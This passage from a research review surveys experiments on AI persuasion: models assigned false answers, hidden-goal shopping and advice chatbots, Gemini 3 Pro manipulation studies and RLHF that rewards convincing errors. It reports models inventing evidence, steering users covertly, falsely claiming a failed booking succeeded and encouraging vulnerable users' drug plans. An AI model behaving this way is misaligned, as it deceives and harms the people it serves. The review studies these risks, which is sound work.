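True answers also seem to persuade better than false ones only in conversation. In the third experiment, with 420 students, some participants received only a one-line hint saying that a particular answer was correct. Among those who got no feedback on their answers, false hints worked at least as well as true ones on the first four questions (32% against 25%). In conversation, the model succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones. Participants could ask it questions, and some false answers are hard to defend.

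One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. It reaches half its day-10 size on day 9, but some advisers had to argue for day 5, and they conceded 54% of the time. Across all questions, models conceded in 8% of conversations when defending a wrong answer and in just one of 1,467 when defending a right one. When Jones and colleagues left out the conversations with concessions, the pooled truth advantage shrank slightly and fell just short of statistical significance.

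Part of truth's advantage therefore comes from models failing to follow instructions, as when GPT-4o changed sides while arguing for conspiracy theories. This part may not last, because GPT-5, the adviser in the fourth experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations. However, the researchers had by then dropped the questions that produced the most concessions.

### Explanations and arguments that people only read

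Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied written explanations instead of conversations. They had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, write explanations for both correct and incorrect verdicts on whether news headlines were true. In the headline part of the experiment, 589 people rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict and could then change their ratings. Some saw only a label, such as "This is false", while others also saw an explanation.

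Wrong labels alone had large effects, lowering belief in true headlines by about 1.7 points and raising belief in false ones by 0.7. Adding explanations increased these effects by 0.7 and 0.3 points, respectively. For false headlines, an explanation worked less well if its reasons did not logically support its conclusion.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This may be another effect of the head start rather than an advantage of falsehood itself. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only 1 point after an honest explanation, but down 3 after a deceptive one. If participants began with a reasonable sense of which headlines were true, deceptive explanations had more room to change their ratings. The researchers had not planned this comparison,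 and it doesn't establish that lies are more convincing than truths when both have the same room to change ratings.

Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, asked instead whether false evidence persuades better than true evidence for the same conclusion. Their topics, such as whether to ban lab-grown meat or make drone pilots register, have no known right answer. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one-page arguments for each side, and 602 people each read ten of them. Eight groups read arguments that each used one deceptive tactic, a ninth read arguments that combined three, and a control group read arguments that used only facts.

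Two tactics moved people significantly further than the factual arguments did when the message opposed their existing view. Inventing or cherry-picking facts shifted opinion in the intended direction 69.7% of the time, and keeping a claim vague while challenging opponents to disprove it did so 57.3% of the time. Yeo and colleagues report no such advantage for the other six tactics, which included emotional appeals and fake expert endorsements.

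Invented facts worked only half as often (35.2%) on people who already agreed with the message. People who already agree can't shift as far toward it, so the difference doesn't mean that people are more gullible about views they oppose.

In a follow-up, ten people thought aloud as they read. One dismissed a statistic as "too absurdly high" but still found the argument plausible without it. An argument with false numbers can apparently persuade even a reader who doubts them, as long as the rest of it makes sense.

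Knowledge of a subject did not reliably protect people from persuasion. In Yeo and colleagues' study, those who said they knew a topic well resisted opposing messages better. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, self-rated expertise gave no protection, although people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Danry and colleagues found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation. All three studies relied on people's own ratings of their knowledge, so overconfidence may explain some of the difference.

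### Why the results differ

Prior confidence can explain much of the disagreement between the quiz experiments, and it fits the conspiracy results too. Costello and colleagues accepted only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 out of 100. On Jones and colleagues' scale, where 0% means completely unsure which of two answers is right, a rating of 75 corresponds to a confidence of 50%. So everyone in the conspiracy experiments was below the level at which Jones and colleagues' model predicts a truth advantage of about 1 point. With people so unsure, one would expect GPT-4o to promote theories about as well as it refuted them, as it did. A study of firm sceptics might well have found a truth advantage.

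The type of question probably matters as well. The shifts in these experiments were several times larger than those in most studies of political persuasion. Few people care how smooth a shrunken Earth would be, so they lose nothing by deferring to a fluent explanation. People hold moral and political views more firmly, and often for reasons that no single fact would overturn. No one has yet tested both kinds of question with the same design, so it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the subject or from how confident people already were.

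The format affects what participants can discover. Someone in a conversation can question an adviser until the flaw in a bad argument is exposed, which isn't possible with a label on a headline. This helps only if the person knows enough to ask a good question and the adviser can't invent a convincing reply.

It is also unclear whether truth itself causes the advantage where it appears. A language model usually gives the true answer unless instructed otherwise, and models may argue better for answers that their training favours. If so, a model that had learned a falsehood in training might argue for it as persuasively as it now argues for the truth.

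### Human and AI persuaders on false answers

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, with 386 American adults, partly tests this with human persuaders. Some participants advised others, and those who had originally got a question wrong were about as good at arguing for the right answer as those who had known it (57% and 55%). Arguing for the truth seemed to help advisers even when they hadn't originally believed it.

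GPT-5 was the more persuasive adviser overall. People ended up with its answer in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for human advisers. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed with the participant, the success rates were:

| Adviser | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |
| Human | 65% | 33% |

The human advisers had a clear truth advantage. GPT-5's fell just short of statistical significance, but did not differ significantly from the humans'. Still, GPT-5 had its largest lead over humans on wrong answers, as did the models that Liu and colleagues tested.

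People may find it difficult to argue for something they think is false. When human advisers had to argue against their own original answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and only 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the gap was much smaller (56% if it was true and 43% if it was false). Many also knew little about the subject. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". GPT-5 made them in about 5%.

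Of the participants who talked to GPT-5, 94% identified it as an AI. It wrote far faster than the humans did, and its messages were about four times as long.

Of the tactics that Jones and colleagues tracked, flattery was the most consistently linked with success. A model that flattered the participant in its first message had about 2.5 times the odds of winning them over, after the researchers adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may have been a sign that the conversation was already going well. Flattery is also not essential, since GPT-5 was highly persuasive despite flattering people in only 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

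Models made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they defended a wrong answer. Advisers of either kind misled people with true statements alone, which is called paltering, in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. Models may palter mainly when they lack permission to lie, though raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

### Whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser

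Jones and colleagues designed their experiments mainly to test whether people notice that an adviser is unreliable. On the first four questions, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never. In some groups, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table gives the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Participants saw the correct answers | Adviser always right before | Right half of the time | Always wrong before |
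|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: least confident answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: least confident answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: confident, correct answer | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: confident, correct answer | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: confident answer, GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: confident answer, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, an adviser's record had no detectable effect on how persuasive it was. In the third experiment, the adviser that had always been wrong was slightly more persuasive than the one that had always been right (48% against 38%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Both advisers were arguing against a correct answer that people had held with about 95% confidence.

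With feedback, people relied much more on the good adviser (67% against 21%), but feedback didn't fully protect them from bad advice. In the first experiment, 61% of people who had just watched an adviser get four questions wrong let it change their mind on the fifth. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, which means many followed advice they said they wouldn't trust.

Feedback also had a drawback that doesn't show up in the comparison between good and bad advisers. On the fifth question of the third experiment, every adviser argued for a wrong answer. Seeing the correct answers cut the success of the adviser that had always lied from 48% to 21%, but it raised the success of the one that had been honest until then from 38% to 67%. The average was about 44% with or without feedback. In ordinary life, reliable advisers presumably lie less often than this, so learning whom to trust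 would still be useful on the whole.

People seem to start with a good deal of trust in an AI, but they can gain more as well as lose it. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and is lost rather than earned. GPT-5 won 83% of its first disagreements, before it had any record, and four right answers in a row raised this only to 90%, a difference that could be chance. But the 83% came mostly from conversations in which GPT-5 was right. In a fairer comparison, with true and false answers equally likely, a good record raised its success from 74% to 90%.

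Liu and colleagues' quiz offers some evidence that people can use what they already know to judge how far to trust a persuader. Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point per question, and its influence declined significantly only when it argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had resisted Claude's arguments and kept a right answer with at least 80% confidence, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. But knowledgeable or stubborn people are more likely to resist anyway, which may explain part of this difference.

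Jones and colleagues' participants didn't generalise in this way. Without feedback, they often resisted false answers in the early conversations but trusted the adviser just as much in the last one. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was bad. They had no money at stake, whereas Liu and colleagues' quiz takers lost money whenever a persuader misled them.

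People were also poor at telling why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong adviser rated honest error (5.7 out of 7) and instructions to mislead (5.9) about equally likely. Someone who mistakes deliberate deception for honest error may keep using the same chatbot, just a little more carefully.

### Whether people check what a chatbot tells them

Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, but outside an experiment people can get feedback by checking claims themselves. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new health assistant. Each sent it one question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

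Participants who had a chattier version of the assistant trusted it more. Liao and Sundar suggest that a conversational style makes people less likely to think of the AI as a mere machine, incapable of judgement. The study also varied whether the assistant offered a way to verify its answer. It showed either nothing, a small warning icon, an optional button or a button that people had to click before going on.

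McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that nearly half of the participants verified the information when they had the option. Trust fell only among those who clicked to verify. The warning icon was not enough on its own, so about half of the people who had the tool were left unprotected. Because everyone in the study received false advice, it can't show whether true advice would have been more convincing.

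Yazan and colleagues let 199 people search the web freely while a chatbot answered six factual questions, three of them wrongly. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Many people still accepted wrong answers. Whether someone checked depended more on the person than on the answer, with some people checking everything and others nothing. People agreed with a warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with a neutral one's, so a friendlier style did harm, as in Liao and Sundar's study.

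### Whether lying models would lose their power to persuade

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford (2025) argues that research on AI persuasion is mostly good news. In two large political studies, facts and evidence persuaded people more than psychological techniques or personalised messages did. Language models therefore seem to change minds by giving reasons, as people do, rather than by any secret method. Stafford expects that models which begin "pushing out lies" will lose people's trust and, with it, the ability to influence them. After all, books full of lies have existed for thousands of years, and readers have not come to believe everything they read.

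The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because people respond to what appears to be evidence even when it is false. Inventing facts was the most effective tactic in Yeo and colleagues' study, and it worked because people respect evidence, the same trait that Stafford finds encouraging. In the political studies, the more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate.

Stafford's prediction about trust holds up better, but only when people promptly learn the correct answers. In that case they withdrew trust from a lying adviser, but they didn't when nobody told them the answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a film's release date may soon find out that it was wrong, but someone who asks about a diet, an investment or a historical event may not find out for years, if ever. A model that is usually honest would also be hard to catch this way, because its correct answers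 give people reason to believe its occasional lies.

However, Jones and colleagues tested individuals over five short conversations, while Stafford's argument is about whole societies over a longer period. Journalists and fact-checkers can expose a model that lies, and people who never noticed the lies may then stop trusting it. None of these experiments includes such exposure. It would probably work best against a well-known chatbot that misleads many users in the same way. It would work less well when an operator secretly instructs an ordinary model to lie about one subject, because most people would still find that model helpful and fairly accurate.

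## Experiments in which the chatbot has a hidden goal, such as a sale

An operator with something to sell has an obvious reason to give a chatbot secret instructions of this kind. Several experiments imitate this situation. A participant discusses a choice, such as which product to buy or which investment to make, with an assistant that seems to be there to help, but the researchers have instructed it to favour one option. They then compare the participant's choice with those of people whose assistant favoured a different option, or none.

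In the conspiracy and quiz experiments, participants could see which position the chatbot was arguing for. A shopping assistant can hide that it is promoting a particular product. It can ask what someone wants, present that product as the best match and say nothing false about it. The customer may still wrongly believe that the assistant picked the product for their benefit.

Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind with GPT-4, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*. Participants made a hypothetical choice between two products, and the researchers told the assistant to steer them subtly towards one without lying. The researchers estimate that about 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. About 39% did not notice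 any steering. The assistant also had a significant effect on participants who did notice, so noticing offered only limited protection.

### Choices with a harmful option

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people choices in which some options were clearly meant to be bad for them, whereas a customer who buys one decent product instead of another may lose nothing. Each participant worked through three hypothetical scenarios, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The scenarios were either financial, such as a purchase, or emotional, such as a conflict with another person. The harmful financial options included products that exceeded the person's needs, and the harmful emotional ones included blaming oneself.

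Some participants talked to a neutral assistant that tried to serve their interests. A second group talked to an assistant with a hidden goal, and a third to one that also had a set of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which people switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

| Assistant | Financial: switched to harmful | Financial: switched to best | Emotional: switched to harmful | Emotional: switched to best |
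|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different financial figures for the neutral assistant (35.8%) and the one with a hidden goal (62.3%). With those figures, the gap would be about 27 points instead of 33, which is still large.

No participants made these decisions without an assistant, so the gap combines the damage from bad advice with the loss of the good advice that the neutral assistant would have given. Even after participants talked to the neutral assistant, more than a quarter of financial decisions moved to a harmful option. Some participants may have disagreed with the researchers about which options were harmful, and disagreeing had no consequences for them.

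The conversations in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) were closer to everyday requests for advice. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each picked a question they might plausibly ask a chatbot, such as "Should I start investing?", and discussed it with GPT-4o. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as getting people to spend more. In others it had a benevolent one or none. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

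Ratings in Shen and colleagues' study changed by 15.7 points on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 13.6 points by which GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories. It ignores direction, so a person who moved 20 points away from the chatbot's goal counts as much as one who moved 20 points towards it. It also includes the conversations without a hidden incentive. The odds of shifting towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the model had a harmful incentive, which is better evidence of steering than the average change.

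Shen and colleagues found nearly the same average change when they repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people. But they measured beliefs only at the end of the session and avoided extreme or high-stakes subjects. The ratings also don't show whether anyone who became keener on risky investments would have put money into one.

### Google DeepMind's studies of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further by asking people to act on their choices, with small sums of money at stake. Their nine studies covered three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries, with 3,590 participants in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. All nine followed the same steps:

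1. Participants gave their initial view on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. About a third of them read cards that made a one-sided case for one option. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to favour one option, for at least five turns.
3. They gave their view again.
4. They decided whether to take two further actions, one of which would cost them part of their bonus.

In the policy studies, participants considered a randomly assigned proposal, such as ending federal funding for American public broadcasters. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of a roughly $3 bonus to a civic non-profit.

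Participants in the finance studies thought they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a riskier one. They could then ask to consult a financial adviser, and could bet an extra, real dollar on their chosen mix, believing the dollar might double or lose half its value.

In the health studies, participants compared two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One worked better but had worse side effects. Participants could ask to consult a health adviser, and could give up some of their bonus for a few days' supply.

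The researchers invented the non-profits, funds and supplements. They barred participants from leaving the browser window, partly so that nobody could look up the non-profits.

Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal and one of two sets of instructions. The explicit instructions told it to pursue the goal using particular manipulative cues. The other set named no cues and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. The studies therefore measure manipulation more broadly than lying. With the second set, the chatbot could follow its instructions by choosing true arguments for one side. Of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues looked for, which included guilt and false urgency, only false promises plainly require saying something untrue. There is also some tension between telling a chatbot not to deceive people and hiding its goal from them.

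The table shows the main results as percentages, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix. "Switched sides" covers people who began on the opposite side from the cards or chatbot. "Moved further" covers those who began neutral or already on the favoured side and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with hidden goal only | Chatbot with explicit instructions to manipulate |
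|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: moved further | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: moved further | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: staked the extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: moved further | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

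Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can make an effect sound larger than it is. The largest is for people in the finance studies who moved further towards a fund they already favoured or felt neutral about. With the explicitly manipulative chatbot, 316 people did this and 328 did not. With the cards, 99 did and 489 did not. The odds ratio is

(316 / 328) / (99 / 489) = 0.963 / 0.202 ≈ 4.76

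The share of people who moved rose from 17% to 49%, so they were about three times as likely to move, rather than nearly five times.

The effects on behaviour were much smaller, and were statistically significant only in finance, where the share of people who staked their extra dollar rose from 52% to about 60%. Even this rise is hard to interpret as obedience to the chatbot, because participants staked the dollar on whatever mix of funds they had chosen. Talking the decision through may just have made them more confident.

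Of the free actions, only signing the petition showed a significant effect. About 34% of card readers signed, compared with 39% and 40% of the two groups who talked to the chatbot. In finance and health, the free action was asking to consult a professional adviser. This request could equally reflect enthusiasm for the product or sensible caution, so it is a poor measure of harm.

### Why the chatbot seemed weakest on health

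On health, the chatbot with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards at moving people further towards a supplement. The explicitly manipulative chatbot beat the cards only among people who initially preferred the other supplement. Much of this result may come from the cards, so it does not establish that people are hard to manipulate about their health.

The health cards contained purported quotes from members of a focus group who had tried the supplements. One reported being "out cold in 15 minutes" after taking a sleep aid. The finance cards, which gave analysts' opinions, and the policy cards, which summarised arguments from search results, were probably less vivid. The health cards moved 58% of people further in the favoured direction, compared with 17% for the finance cards. The explicitly manipulative chatbot moved a larger share of people on health (59%) than on finance (49%), but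 its odds ratio relative to the cards was 1.04 on health and 4.76 on finance.

The cards can't fully explain the gap between health and finance, because the chatbot with only a hidden goal also got fewer people to switch sides on health (41%, compared with 62% on finance). Participants found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, which would make for a dull conversation. A seller using a chatbot without that training might persuade more people.

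### Differences between countries

Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to act on their views about policy and health, including with money, even though fewer of them had shifted their views further in the favoured direction. British and American participants were more alike, although Americans donated more often in the policy studies.

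These comparisons pool everyone in a country, including people who only read cards. They show that people's willingness to change their minds or give up a bonus varies by country, but not that Gemini had more influence in one country than another. The policies also differed by country, and the value of the money may have differed too. The paper gives the extra investment bonus in India as ₹180 in one passage and ₹60 in another. A company that tests a chatbot only on Americans could still badly misjudge how people elsewhere would respond to it.

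### Manipulative tactics and actual influence

In the policy studies, Gemini used manipulative cues more than three times as often with the explicit instructions, yet it was hardly more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in these studies, because they had checked their automated judge only on policy. But the explicit instructions raised the share of people who switched sides in the health studies from 41% to 55%, and the share who moved further in the finance studies from 42% to 49%, both statistically significant differences. Perhaps manipulative cues worked better on those subjects, or perhaps the rule against deception held back the chatbot that had only a hidden goal. It is hard to tell without a count of cues and falsehoods in those conversations.

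The count of cues is also uncertain, because the judge, a language model, was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of difficult ones. Cues may differ in their effects. Disparaging a group of people and casting doubt on sources such as the news media were associated with more belief change, but appeals to fear and guilt were not. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour.

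Similarly, Sabour and colleagues found that an assistant with a hidden goal and a list of manipulation tactics led people to harmful options no more often than one with only the hidden goal. The tactics may also have aroused more suspicion. In the financial scenarios, 29% of people who faced them mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being prompted, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden goal. Most people in both groups still described the assistant as helpful.

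The most likely explanation is that a competent model with a goal can already praise one option, play down another and answer objections without being given a list of tactics. Appeals to guilt or urgency may add little, and some people will recognise them as pressure.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether software for detecting manipulation could identify the conversations that changed people's minds most. They applied the prompts from four existing detection methods to all 1,035 conversations. Scores for truthfulness, fairness and the presence of manipulation barely correlated with how much people's beliefs changed. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly, and only weakly (0.14).

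Part of this failure may come from the measure, which treats movement in both directions as the same, so a detector that correctly spots pressure in one direction can't predict it. When Shen and colleagues instead asked language models to predict each person's final rating, the predicted changes correlated moderately with the real ones (0.38 to 0.46). But these models were also given the person's starting rating, which by itself helps predict the change, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to rise.

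Searching a chatbot's messages for manipulative language can still reveal process harm, but it is likely to miss one that steers people through advice that looks ordinary.

### How Google uses the results

Google DeepMind's studies inform the company's Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for deciding when a model needs extra protection. The framework sets "critical capability levels", which are abilities that would raise the risk of severe harm if Google took no precautions. In September 2025, Google added a level for harmful manipulation. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the new level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations.

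Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model did not reach this level, or even the lower threshold that would have triggered a closer look. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the non-AI comparison, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change.

The framework counts only outcome harms, so a model that often tried to manipulate people but failed would not come close to the critical level. This makes experiments with people hard to replace. If manipulative cues don't reliably predict influence, Google cannot infer how dangerous a model is by counting those cues in test conversations.

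Conclusions about severe harm are hard to draw from experiments with a one-dollar stake, though. A comparison with earlier models can show whether the risk has grown, but not how large it was to begin with. Writing for Google DeepMind, King (2026) acknowledges in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in these studies does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour. The company is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs.

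The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* introduced lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. These levels cover some dangers, but not manipulation. A lower level for manipulation might be useful for cases such as a chatbot that costs millions of people a few dollars each.

### From invented products to real sales

An invented supplement has no reputation, and participants know no one who has tried it. The quiz experiments showed that people who are unsure of an answer are easier to persuade, so a chatbot probably has more influence over a choice between two unknown products than over one between familiar brands. The money in these studies was also a gift from the researchers, so participants had little reason to mind losing part of it. Both features would tend to exaggerate a chatbot's influence over real customers.

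Other features have the opposite effect. A real seller's assistant might talk to the same customer for months, learn what they respond to and try again after a refusal. It would also be selling something that the customer had come to buy. Experiments with invented products can't show which of these influences is stronger.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) came closer to a real sale. In the experiment, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed biased and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column gives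 the average share of the books people named that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
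| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, and a chatbot that merely listed sponsored books first raised that rate little or not at all. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people did raise it, and the five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded.

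The models rarely had to lie, and outright fabrication was only about 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. The models wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book and added more caveats to its rivals. Disparaging or neglecting the alternatives predicted success better than praising the sponsored book did, but this is only a correlation because the models chose their own tactics.

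The labels and warning did not significantly reduce persuasion. Advice during the conversation may work better. In a study of 120 people, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (*LLM Wardens*, 2026) found that warnings from a second model greatly reduced how much a chatbot with a hidden goal steered people, but also somewhat undermined honest advice.

Salvi and colleagues tested how much people valued their books by offering them a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots had really convinced people, because those who had merely given in would have taken the money. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, only about 5% more of the people in the persuasion groups switched to the dollar.

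The equal rates suggest that steered customers were no less happy with their choice than other customers. But "conviction" seems too strong when roughly two-thirds of people preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue where the average price was $7.40. Most of them can't have wanted any of the books very much, and it is easier to influence which of several barely wanted things people choose than to get them to spend their own money.

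The chatbots moved demand from some books to others without increasing the number of people who kept a book. This could still be worth a lot to a sponsor. If people kept sponsored books at the typical rate of about 35%, the number kept per 100 shoppers would rise from about 8 with the search page to about 21 with the persuasive chatbot.

The customers' losses are less clear. The chatbot's catalogue search returned the five books closest to a request and marked one at random as sponsored, so even customers steered to that book usually got something close to what they had asked for. Sabour and colleagues' participants faced harmful options, but their choices were hypothetical. Akbulut and colleagues' participants had money at stake, but neither fund nor supplement was clearly the wrong choice. None of these experiments shows how often a chatbot could get people to spend their own money on something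 bad for them. A company could find out in its own shop by randomly varying the assistant's instructions and counting purchases, returns and complaints, though its customers would be in an experiment without knowing it.

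## How training to persuade or to please produces falsehoods

A shop that recorded its sales in this way could train its assistant on the conversations that ended in a purchase. If exaggeration sold more, the training would teach the assistant to exaggerate, even if nobody told it to. The same can happen whenever a model's reward depends on convincing or pleasing someone, because people reward answers that seem right and often can't check whether they are.

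### Why convincing errors earn rewards

Developers train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Developers want correct answers, but they train on the score, which predicts how people with limited time would rate an answer. If those people rate confident answers too highly, the reward model will also score them too highly, and the chatbot will learn to sound confident.

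Suppose that a chatbot knows the answers to 70 of every 100 questions. Users approve of correct answers 80% of the time and of "I don't know" 20% of the time. The chatbot could admit ignorance on the other 30 questions or invent convincing answers to them. Users catch a quarter of the inventions and approve of the rest at the usual 80%, so an invention wins approval 60% of the time. The average approval is then

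admitting ignorance: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

inventing answers: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74

Training for approval favours the chatbot that gives 30 false answers over the one that gives none. The honest chatbot would get more approval only if users caught more than three-quarters of the false answers.

However, a chatbot that learned the 30 missing answers would do better still, with an average of 0.80. A reward for convincing people therefore works against the truth mainly when the model can't find out the truth or when people don't want to hear it.

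### Evaluators who missed more errors

Wen and colleagues tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. They trained both with rewards meant to imitate human judgement, then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after the training. The judges had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

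The training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 points but barely improved correctness. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
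| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Both versions of the story model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more believable and its arguments more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators thought to run. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, so they had a reason to look for mistakes.

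Wen and colleagues presented these results as an accidental effect of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after examining the experiment's code. The code cut off each story after about 480 tokens (fragments of words), although the stories averaged about 5,000. In at least 86% of cases, the shortened story did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

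They then gave both models the full stories, which required a newer chatbot model, and let the chatbot reason before answering. Training now raised the chatbot's accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the chatbot learned little, although its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. This fits the numerical example, because a model that can find the right answer has a better way to win approval than inventing evidence.

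*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts off text, and that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either. The second point is reasonable, since people often rate answers about documents they haven't read. But a developer would not normally train a chatbot to answer questions about a document it hasn't read.

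Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings, without the human evaluators. The programming results may hold up better, because the code cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues' experiment is still good evidence that a model can become better at getting people to accept wrong answers, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

### Users who reward bad advice

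Chandna and colleagues accept that training on ratings from users, rather than from paid evaluators, has led real products to mislead people. A chatbot usually knows nothing about a paid evaluator, but it can learn a good deal about a user during a conversation.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot mentioned the error, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage users who told it they wanted to do something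 harmful, such as taking drugs, because they rated it highly for doing so.

Most real users would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment, making only a minority of users susceptible. Even when only 2% were, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the background information did not describe them as gullible.

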